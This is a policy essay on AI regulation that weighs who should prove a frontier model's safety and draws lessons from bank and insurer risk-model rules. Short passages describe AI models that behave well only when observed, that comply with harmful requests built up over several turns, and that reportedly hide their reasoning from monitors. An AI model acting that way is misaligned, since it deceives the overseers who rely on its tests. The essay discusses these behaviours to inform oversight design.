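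The suggested evidence comes from the model's behaviour, its internal workings and how the developer built it. One proposed exercise starts with 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they appear to be observed. All the models give the same outputs on the chosen inputs, so the developer has to find the deceptive ones by examining their internals. The developer would also need good security, an emergency plan and a strong safety culture, which outside assessors might judge through interviews and site visits, as they do at nuclear plants.

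Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend using affirmative safety to get developers to comply with limits on severe risks. They note that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range, and they call for safety margins to cover the uncertainty. Suppose a developer's estimates run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 100,000. The best guess might be well below the limit, but the developer hasn't ruled out a risk ten times the limit. A regulator that follows their advice to err on the side of safety would refuse relief.

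They also favour thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because waiting for precise ones would leave developers with none. This is sensible, but a rough threshold makes it harder to know how much a developer has proved by meeting it.

#### The UK committee's proposal

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of British MPs, recommended something close to this position in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release". The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but only with their developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee points out that this testing does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments disagree; in practice, the company's view then prevails.

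Developers told a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the hearings showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and a new regulator could delay or prohibit a release. Any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a reassessment.

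This would close two of the gaps in the EU's rules. The hospital developer could no longer choose its own $5 million limit, and a developer that won relief for a mediocre model couldn't keep that relief after six months of further training unless the evidence was reviewed again. The summary of the proposal doesn't specify a standard of proof, though, so it's unclear how much evidence "substantiate" would require.

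The committee's recommendations are not law. In an April 2026 answer, a UK minister said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This leaves room for stricter treatment of a few advanced models. California may move in a similar direction. On the day the committee published its report, the governor released recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

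### Why the burden should fall on the developer

The developer knows the most about its model because it has the training records, the test results and the logs of how often the safeguards fail. It also controls much of the risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the potential for misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that responsibility for preventing harm should sit with those best able to prevent it. Its main concern was developers who pass liability on to their customers, but the same reasoning supports making developers prove their claims to a regulator.

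If the only argument were that developers have better information, it would justify only a duty to hand over evidence. The regulator could demand the logs and still have to prove that the model was dangerous. Developers should bear the burden of proof because some of the most important evidence doesn't exist until somebody looks for it. If a developer never tests whether its safeguards really stop 90% of attempts, a regulator that bears the burden has nothing to use against it. Shifting the burden to the developer makes the missing test count against its request.

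The developer also gains from the relief, while other people pay for most of the damage if it makes a mistake. Suppose skipping the outside test saves the hospital developer $1 million. If its safeguards stop only half the attempts, the model adds $20 million a year to the damage from ransomware, and hospitals and their insurers pay for it. A developer that might be liable would have more reason to be careful, but victims may struggle to show which AI model an attacker used.

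The developer can also usually produce the evidence most easily. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. A regulator that had to prove danger would need to repeat this work with less access and fewer specialists. But police and intelligence agencies, for example, probably know more than the developer about how many criminal groups attack hospitals, so the government should supply that part of the risk model or at least check it.

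#### Why a clean test proves little

How much we can learn from a clean test result depends on how well the tests detect danger. Suppose 20 of every 100 models like the hospital developer's are over the limit, and in-house tests catch 12 of those 20 and wrongly flag none of the others. Of the 88 models that pass, 8, or about 9%, are dangerous. If the tests caught 19 of the 20, only one of the 81 models that passed, or about 1%, would be dangerous. A developer whose model passed either set of tests could truthfully report that it had found no problem.

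A regulator therefore needs to know how well the tests detect danger. The exercise with 100 models helps measure this because the testers know which models are deceptive and can count how many the developer finds. But deception that researchers train into a model may be easier to find than deception that arises by accident.

Current safety tests can easily miss dangers. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model might refuse a dangerous request made in a single message but help a user who works up to it over several. The company also found that results can change with details as small as the order of the answer options. The newest models may have worse problems. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays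 claims by unnamed sources that some unreleased models show signs of concealing their reasoning from the people who monitor them.

#### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Some mistaken grants of relief can't be undone. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them and keep using the model after the company withdraws it. The UK committee heard that developers can't reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely. The EU Code gives developers six months to replace a failed reference model, but that would do nothing to contain the harm from a model they can't recall. The case for proof before release is weaker if users can reach the model only through the developer's servers, because the developer can shut it down, although it can't reverse attacks that have already happened.

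A wrong refusal can also do permanent harm. Critics of the US drug regulator say its caution has kept safe and effective medicines from patients, some of whom could not wait. Nuclear power and aviation are more convenient examples for supporters of strict rules, because people tend to think excessive caution in those industries costs only money. An AI model that speeds up medical research may be more like a new drug. But refusing a developer relief from an outside test usually does much less harm than refusing to allow a model's release.

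### Is it a ban in disguise?

The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable AI model is safe. In online debates, critics have argued that a rule requiring such proof, if taken literally, would ban all development of these models. The rule would make sense if engineers knew of safe designs and the law only had to push companies towards them. Otherwise, it requires something that even the most careful company can't provide.

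Supporters' own writing gives this objection a lot of force. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. They also knew of few formal guarantees for advanced models and no way to ensure that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the UK institute stressed that year that it would not designate any AI system as "safe".

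Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds that researchers still haven't agreed on how to test whether AI systems, as they become more capable, would try to weaken people's control over them. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. It would be even harder to establish that a risk is as low as 1 in 100,000, which ordinary testing can hardly confirm.

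Supporters reply that developers have to produce evidence, not certainty. A limit of 1 in 100,000 already allows some risk, and the regulator could consider many kinds of evidence, including how the developer trained the model. Some developers could meet a demanding standard today. If a model fails at every step of an attack even when skilled testers give it good tools and plenty of time, there is a strong case that it adds little to the risk of that attack.

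I think this reply works, but it gives up a good deal.

If certainty isn't required, the rule's effect depends on the standard of proof, which assigning the burden to the developer doesn't settle. If a regulator accepts a report that a company spent heavily on testing and found no problems, it is relying on the same weak evidence that supporters object to. If it insists on strong evidence about the most capable models, some of them will fail because the methods to produce it don't exist yet. For those models, the rule is a ban until the methods are developed, which supporters can defend but should acknowledge.

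The objection is much weaker against a rule about relief. A developer that can't prove its model is safe enough to skip an outside test has to take the test, and it can still release the model if the results are acceptable. Failing to prove safety amounts to a ban only when the developer wants relief from a duty not to release the model without proof. A regulator could therefore put the burden of proof on developers who want relief without deciding whether every new model needs a licence.

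### Who can afford the proof

Proof also costs money, and much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on a $2 million safety case, while one with $20 million would spend 10%. Large companies also have more past models to use as references and more staff who know what regulators expect. A strict rule could therefore protect them from competition, even if nobody intended it to.

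Supporters respond by limiting who has to provide the proof. Wasil and colleagues intend their approach only for advanced, high-risk systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* likewise calls for fewer and less demanding requirements for low-risk systems and no unjustified burdens on business. This would spare most small firms, which use or adapt AI models without building the most capable ones. It wouldn't help a small developer whose model is high-risk, and somebody would still have to decide which models are high-risk.

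Exempting a small developer because of its size would be a mistake, since a ransomware attack does the same damage to a hospital whether the AI model used in it came from a large company or a small one. It would be better to make the proof cheaper. A government could pay for shared tests and publish standard risk models, so that a small developer would need to add only the evidence about its own model and safeguards. This would reduce large companies' advantage but not eliminate it.

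## The case for accepting developers' assessments

Supporters of the opposite approach would let a developer act on its own assessment and deal with mistakes when they come to light. They disagree about what the developer should have to do in return. Some would make it publish its assessment, report incidents and pay a penalty for false statements. Others would impose no duty, or grant relief readily, unless officials can show a specific danger. Both approaches are much less burdensome than licensing, but the government would get very little information under the second, rather than the regular supply it would get under the first.

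### Trusting developers and verifying afterwards

California's SB 53 is the main example of the first approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind it. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to address both problems by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check their claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

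Suppose a legislature had required every developer to give its model a written exam about hacking. Companies would have kept focusing on the exam even after models began to break into networks on their own. If each company instead publishes the tests it uses, the state can compare them and see which ones gave warning of real trouble.

The idea goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025). An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had failed, and the state bills that followed focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also supports such a duty. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

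Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments before releasing it, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The developer must also disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Safety staff who suffer retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk can sue. Much of this adds little work for the big companies because, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes, they already claimed to do it.

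In spring 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release, as Dean Ball describes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. This gives supporters of accepting developers' assessments some useful evidence that a company can find a danger in its own model, disclose it and hold the model back, though a rival with less money or a weaker safety team might not. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes Mythos as a sign that a laissez-faire approach is unlikely to work. He wants private organisations to do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

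Verification is the weak part of SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the state Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Ziosi and colleagues agree that SB 53 should not be the final step and that California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

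Incident reports have a similar problem because they depend on a company recognising that it must file one. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident under the EU's rules, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has gone further than California by requiring annual independent audits of the most advanced models. These audits take place even if no leak or disaster has prompted them.

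Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the outcome. The report discloses that one writer now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives incident reports, while Ball, who was an adviser, has moved to OpenAI. This is a good reason to want support from people without such ties, though it doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

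### Leaving the burden with government

Few people defend the pure form of the second approach, in which no duty applies until officials show a specific danger. The closest thing to it in US policy is probably the White House's March 2026 framework for AI legislation. *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, reports that in this framework the White House prefers existing agencies to a new regulator, is sceptical of prescriptive rules and focuses on demonstrable harms. The framework makes recommendations to Congress and imposes no obligations itself.

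Other writers support parts of the position. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* accepts that AI needs regulation but argues that nobody in government can or should work out the rules, so the industry has to. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, also wants AI leaders to look for solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks governments can regulate most uses of AI but face structural obstacles to regulating its development. None of these arguments requires officials to prove danger. Senator Cruz's waiver bill doesn't either, since companies would have to apply and describe their risks, though automatic approval would have much the same effect as requiring that proof.

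The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026, relies on voluntary commitments. The text, as published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies understand they have to police themselves, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

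On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, by including an outside auditor. But it has no legal penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. As under SB 813, an auditor could therefore check a company's procedures without checking its risk estimates. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law later, so they weren't saying that government should stay out.

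The best argument for the second approach is that government can do harm too. Ball worries that a licensing body for AI would have too much power over a technology that affects everything, and that both the industry and its opponents would pressure it. In a passage reproduced in Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, James Pethokoukis of AEI warns that rules rarely work as intended, and that rules written in a panic are even worse. Requiring officials to show a specific danger first would make it harder for them to act out of panic or favouritism.

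But officials would often lack the evidence, for the reasons given in the last section. In that section's example, if public information let officials prove their case against only five of the 20 dangerous models, the other 15 would get relief. The rule would also reward developers for publishing less, because officials would have less evidence to use against them.

Government may still intervene when there is no standing duty. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. A published rule would have given companies more warning and let outsiders judge whether officials applied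 it fairly.

### What delay costs

Both groups argue that safety duties take time and keep useful products from people. The length of the delay has been disputed. A draft of Trump's June 2026 executive order asked developers for 90 days of access to advanced models before release, and the final version asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Developers can decline even the shorter period. Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reports.

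The hospital case shows when this argument works. Suppose the outside test costs $1 million and takes a month, and each month of delay costs users $2 million in lost benefits, for a total of $3 million. If the safeguards stop only half of attempts, the test reveals this and the developer improves them to stop 90% before release. That cuts a year's added damage from $20 million to $4 million, so the test is worth its cost if the chance that the safeguards are this weak is above 3/16, or about 19%. If the test takes three months, the total cost is $7 million and the chance has to be above 44%.

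A regulator that ignored these costs could do more harm than good, but the same calculation favours testing when the possible damage is large. If a test had more than a 0.3% chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, it would be worth a one-month delay. The cost of delay is therefore a good reason to set a deadline for the evaluator and let it start before the model is finished, but a weak reason to skip the test.

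Some of the cost comes from many different rules. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, warned of a patchwork when more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the United States. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants a federal law that overrides state rules for the same reason. That would save companies from preparing several versions of the same report, but Congress would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof, because a strict national rule would end the patchwork as well as a lenient one.

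Disclosure also has risks. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* objects that SB 53's published reports could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. A developer could avoid most of this risk by giving the sensitive details to the regulator in confidence, but outside researchers could not then check them.

### Who has the staff and the access

Regulators also have fewer specialists than the companies and usually can't inspect the models. A regulator that doesn't understand a risk model may reject a good one or accept a bad one that is impressively presented. In a survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

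The lack of access is partly a result of the rules, since a law can require developers to provide access. The shortage of staff is harder to fix, but it isn't a reason to accept assessments unchecked, because a regulator without enough staff to review a developer's case also lacks the staff to build a case against it. Verifying assessments afterwards takes staff too, and they may have to do all the work at once after an accident.

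An outside body could do some of the checking. Kelly, in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, suggests a non-profit body to certify AI systems for banks, which can't see the training data or algorithms of the systems they buy. The body could inspect these under strict confidentiality agreements. Ramzanali and Lenhart mention a related proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers. Such a body might attract staff that a government couldn't afford, but it would need protection from the companies it judged, especially if they funded it.

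### When a test goes out of date

A test written into law can become useless while companies still have to pass it. The Carnegie Endowment reports that critics of SB 1047 had a similar worry about its fixed thresholds, which could come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous. In banking, US regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on checking risk models in April 2026. Kelly says the new version dropped box-ticking checks that did more to protect banks from their supervisors than to manage risk.

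AI developers can't wait 15 years for a better test. But the bank regulators changed how banks should check their models while still expecting them to do so. An AI law could likewise set the duty to check models and the acceptable level of risk, and let a regulator update the tests every few months. The EU Code already does something similar by requiring benchmarks that are at least state of the art without naming specific ones. Developers would be less certain about what they had to pass, which is a real drawback, but they would not be preparing for an obsolete test.

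### Can penalties replace proof?

If developers don't have to prove safety first, the threat of punishment has to keep them honest. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for this purpose. Only the Attorney General can seek a fine, and people harmed by a violation can't sue under the law itself. The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. A single maximum fine is a thousandth of the smallest financial loss that the law counts as catastrophic.

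The fine is for breaking the rules, so it only has to make lying unprofitable, not match the harm. Suppose a state granted relief to any developer that published a favourable assessment, and a false one saved the developer $3 million. If the state caught one lie in four, the fine would have to be more than $12 million, since a quarter of that is $3 million. Most large developers could pay this, so a law with a higher cap on fines could deter lies that the state had a reasonable chance of finding. Damage to a company's reputation would also help deter them.

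Such a fine would do much less about honest mistakes. If the hospital developer sincerely but wrongly believed that its safeguards stopped 90% of attempts, it would not have lied, and hospitals would still suffer the damage. It might decide not to test the safeguards again, because after a bad result it would know that its published figure was false. A careful lawyer might advise it to publish no figure at all.

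Liability for the harm itself could cover honest mistakes too. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, one of the critics AP quotes on the accord, wants "robust legal liability" along with regulation. But liability works badly when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. A company that cares only about its finances will buy a safeguard if

cost of safeguard < reduction in probability × the smaller of (harm, what the company can pay)

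If a disaster that would cause $100 billion in damage had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a safeguard that removed the risk would prevent $100 million in expected damage a year. At $50 million a year, it would be worth buying. But a developer that could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt would save at most $10 million a year in expected payments, so it would decline. If victims could prove only half the time that the developer's model was responsible, the safeguard would save it at most $5 million a year. Raising the legal penalty wouldn't change this, because the developer would have no more money to lose.

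Most people who run AI companies presumably would not want to cause a disaster, even if they never had to pay for it. But competition makes it expensive to act on that concern when rivals don't. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate harms, since an insurer would want to inspect the safeguards before setting a price, but few insurers could cover a $100 billion loss either.

Regulators can get around the limit on what a company can pay by punishing careless behaviour before it leads to disaster. Developers fail to test safeguards or keep records far more often than they cause catastrophes, and the fines for these failures can be small enough for them to pay. But a regulator can fine a developer for skipping a test only if the developer had a duty to run it.

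## The case for relief earned by tested models: the example of banks

The third position lets a developer earn relief with its own risk model, but only after the risk model has passed tests the regulator set in advance. The relief shrinks if the risk model does badly and ends if it fails outright. Bank regulators have worked this way since the late 1990s, and their rules are the most developed example.

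### Lower capital as the relief

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called capital. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and investments, $92 billion of debts and $8 billion of capital. If it loses $5 billion, the shareholders bear the loss and depositors can still get all their money back. If it loses $10 billion, it can't repay everyone. Regulators therefore require banks to have more capital when they take more risk. This requirement is the banks' safety obligation, and they would like it to be smaller because they regard capital as an expensive source of funding.

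In 1993, the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that sets international standards, proposed a standard method for measuring the risk of trading losses. Banks asked to use their own risk models instead. The committee agreed in 1995, on condition that the banks also met strict standards for managing risk.

The relief is the difference between the two results. If the standard method requires $450 million of capital and the bank's own risk model leads to a requirement of $300 million (hypothetical figures), the bank can hold $150 million less. It still has to hold capital and measure its risk every day.

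### The 1996 backtest

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out how supervisors should check these risk models. Each day, the bank estimates its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million that day, the day counts as an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce two or three.

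The capital requirement is based on a similar estimate for ten days of trading, multiplied by at least three. The multiplier rises with the number of exceptions:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital if the ten-day estimate is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | $300 million |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | $340 million |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | $350 million |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | $365 million |
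| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | $375 million |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | $385 million |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | $400 million |

For the bank in the example, ten exceptions would cut the relief from $150 million to $50 million.

The backtest uses one-day losses because a bank's investments can change so much in ten days that the comparison would be meaningless. Even in one day, trading and fees can distort the result. The committee therefore urges banks to compare their estimates with both their actual profit or loss and the profit or loss they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's investments. The second is a cleaner test of the calculation, but the first can show that the bank's trading is riskier than the calculation assumes.

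The burden of proof depends on the zone. In the green zone, the results give the supervisor little reason to object. In the yellow zone, the multiplier generally goes up unless the bank proves that its risk model is "fundamentally sound", which it can do by explaining each exception and showing separate results for different parts of its trading business. A supervisor should be more worried if an overseas office reported its investments incorrectly than if markets had an unusually bad week. In the red zone, the multiplier goes up automatically except in the most extraordinary cases, such as a sudden change in markets that causes many exceptions at once.

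AI regulators could copy this arrangement and let a bad result shift the burden to the developer. They then wouldn't have to place it on the same side in every case.

### How often the backtest is wrong

A risk model's true coverage is the share of days on which losses stay within its estimate. It should be 99%. If each day has the same chance p of an exception, and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

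P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

An accurate risk model has p = 1%, which gives it a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. About one accurate model in nine therefore falls in the yellow or red zone by bad luck. A model that covers only 98% of days has, on average, twice as many exceptions as it should, but in a given year it still has a 43.9% chance of four or fewer, which puts it in the green zone, where the bank pays no penalty.

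The first three columns of results below come from the committee's probabilities. The last shows the average capital requirement they imply for a bank whose correct ten-day estimate is $100 million, assuming that losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that supervisors apply every increase.

| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red | Average capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% | $305 million |
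| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% | $293 million |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% | $294 million |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% | $279 million |

The backtest usually catches very bad risk models but often misses slightly bad ones. Even when it does catch one, the penalties alone don't make underestimating risk unprofitable. A bank with 95% coverage will usually be in the red zone, but its estimates are about 29% too low and the multiplier can't go above four, so on average it needs less capital than a bank with an accurate model. To deter underestimation, supervisors have to be willing to make the bank fix its model or stop using it.

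Moving the limits can't remove the errors. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions, only 1.4% of accurate risk models would reach it, but 76.4% of models with only 98% coverage would stay below it. The committee uses three zones because no single limit keeps both errors low.

More data would make the test more reliable. With 1,000 days and a yellow zone starting at 15 exceptions, about 8% of accurate risk models would leave the green zone, and only about 10% of models with 98% coverage would stay in it. But collecting that much data would take four years, by which time the bank might have changed both its risk model and its business. The committee chose to test every quarter on a year of data, and accepted that more models would be misclassified.

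The backtest also does not measure the size of an exception. A bank that loses $11 million on three days when its estimate was $10 million gets the same score as one that loses $200 million on those days. The committee tells supervisors to treat larger excesses as more worrying, but both banks would be in the green zone.

### Getting approval and losing it

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Basel Committee rewrote the rules for trading risk in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, or FRTB. The new rules base capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, which does take the size of extreme losses into account. But the bank-wide backtest still counts breaches of value at risk, so it doesn't directly test expected shortfall.

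The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to provide a year of test results before its supervisor approves a risk model. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2, so the largest increase is still one third. If the bank can't calculate either its estimate or its result for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank can't improve its score by losing the data for its worst days.

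Supervisors also approve and test each trading desk separately, because in a large bank a good desk could otherwise hide a bad one. A desk is a group of traders with its own line of business, such as government bonds. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year on its 99% estimate, or more than 30 on its 97.5% estimate, must go back to the standard method. The first limit is lenient, since by the committee's 1996 probabilities, a desk whose 99% estimate really covers only 95% of days would stay within it about 52% of the time.

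#### The profit-and-loss attribution test

Each desk must also pass a test of whether its risk model includes the right causes of profit and loss. Banks often value their investments in detail for the traders but more simply for the risk model. Suppose a desk owns company bonds, and its risk model tracks interest rates but not the chance that the companies will go bankrupt. In a calm year, the model might have no exceptions even though it leaves out one of the desk's biggest risks.

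The attribution test can catch this without waiting for a disaster. At the end of each day, the bank uses the day's actual market movements to calculate the desk's profit or loss twice, once with the traders' system and once with the risk model's simpler valuation. Both calculations assume the desk kept the same investments. After 250 days, the bank compares the two sets of results in two ways.

The first is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two systems rank the days from worst to best. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical. The second measures the largest gap between the two distributions. For example, if the traders' system shows a loss above $1 million on 51 days and the risk model shows one on only 20, the gap at that point is 31/250, or 0.124.

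A desk is in the green zone if its correlation is above 0.80 and the gap is below 0.09. It is in the red zone, and must use the standard method, if its correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. To regain approval, it must reach the green zone and meet the backtesting limits over the previous 12 months.

The two tests catch different mistakes. A risk model that includes every important cause of loss but underestimates how much markets move could pass the attribution test and fail the backtest. The bond desk's risk model could do the opposite. The attribution test is more promising to adapt for AI, where harmful outcomes are rare, because every ordinary day adds useful evidence to it.

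### A floor under the relief

The output floor limits how much relief a bank can earn, however good its risk models appear to be. A bank's capital requirement is a percentage of its total measured risk. If the bank measures that risk with its own models, the total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard methods would give. So if the standard methods lead to a requirement of $10 billion, the bank needs at least $7.25 billion in capital.

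The Basel Committee agreed on this floor in 2017. Banks' risk models had produced very different estimates for the same investments, which made capital figures hard to compare and suggested that some banks were underestimating their risks. A floor limits the damage from errors that the tests miss. It is most valuable for lending, where a bank might not find out for decades that its estimate of an extreme loss was too low.

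With the floor, however, a better risk model may earn a bank nothing. Suppose the standard methods give $9 billion for loans and $1 billion for trading, and the bank's own risk model reduces the figure for loans to $6 billion. The total is then $7 billion, already below the floor, so an excellent risk model for trading would save the bank nothing more. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival* reports that the floor is making large banks consider giving up their own risk models and using the standard methods.

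A floor also depends on the accuracy of the standard method behind it. If that method underestimates a new kind of risk, 72.5% of its estimate will be too low as well.

### Where the rules stand

The Basel standards have no legal force in a country until it adopts them, and adoption of the trading rules has been slow. The EU has applied the rest of the package since January 2025, but it postponed the trading rules for two years and then announced further changes in June 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*, these include a multiplier that offsets the extra capital some banks would need. The changes were due to last three years from January 2027, unless the European Parliament or EU governments objected.

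The European Commission wanted to see what the US and Britain would do first, so that European banks wouldn't be at a disadvantage (The Standard, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*). *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the temporary relief has done little to encourage European banks to use their own risk models. The attribution test may change too; a workshop discussed possible changes in October (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*).

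The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has also chosen to approve banks' own trading risk models one desk at a time, according to its policy text. In 2025, it proposed starting the new rules for these models in January 2028, a year after most of the package.

The largest US banks currently calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard methods and once with their own risk models, and must meet the stricter result (Holland & Knight, 2026). This works much like a floor of 100%. In March 2026, US regulators proposed to replace the two calculations with one and end the "advanced approaches" that rely on banks' risk models (Orrick, 2026). For trading risk, however, the proposal would keep a revised model-based approach and add a standard method as a fallback, according to the OCC (2026), one of the three agencies behind it.

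So the US would keep banks' own risk models for trading, where results arrive every day, and drop them for lending, where the models are much harder to test. The regulators' stated reasons are broader than ease of testing. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* says the standardised requirements are meant to avoid the perceived uncertainty and volatility of current model-based methods.

On 1 December 2026, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that the agencies expected to finish the rules shortly, but the Fed gave no specific date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The March proposal set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). The proposal would reduce requirements for the big Wall Street banks by about 5%, while a 2023 draft would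 have raised them by as much as 20% (Portfolio.hu, *Lazít a Fed*, 2026).

Banks lobbied hard for that change. Relief is still political when the tests are precise, because governments decide how much capital to require and when the rules start. AI developers also operate internationally and could use the same argument about foreign competitors to weaken or delay a test.

### Using the same risk model to run the business

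Insurers' risk models are harder to test than banks'. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurance companies, an insurer needs enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. It can calculate that amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own risk model. Nobody can backtest a one-in-200-year loss the way banks backtest daily losses, so supervisors also look at how the insurer uses its model.

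The "use test" requires an insurer to show that its risk model is widely used in the company and plays an important role in how it manages risk, makes decisions and allocates capital. If an insurer tells its supervisor that a severe flood would cost $200 million, but its managers buy enough reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for a $500 million flood, they may not believe the lower figure. They might simply be cautious, but the supervisor should ask about the difference, and they should be able to explain it.

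The test makes it more expensive to keep one risk model for the regulator and another for the business. An insurer that underestimates flood risk to hold less capital would also set its premiums too low and lose money on its customers. Staff who use the figures every day may notice mistakes that a supervisor would miss.

An AI regulator could ask the hospital developer for similar evidence that it really expects its safeguards to stop 90% of attempts. If the developer's security team plans for 60%, or its managers used a different figure when deciding who should have access, the regulator shouldn't accept 90%. Emails, budgets and meeting minutes from before the application would be more convincing than documents written for the regulator.

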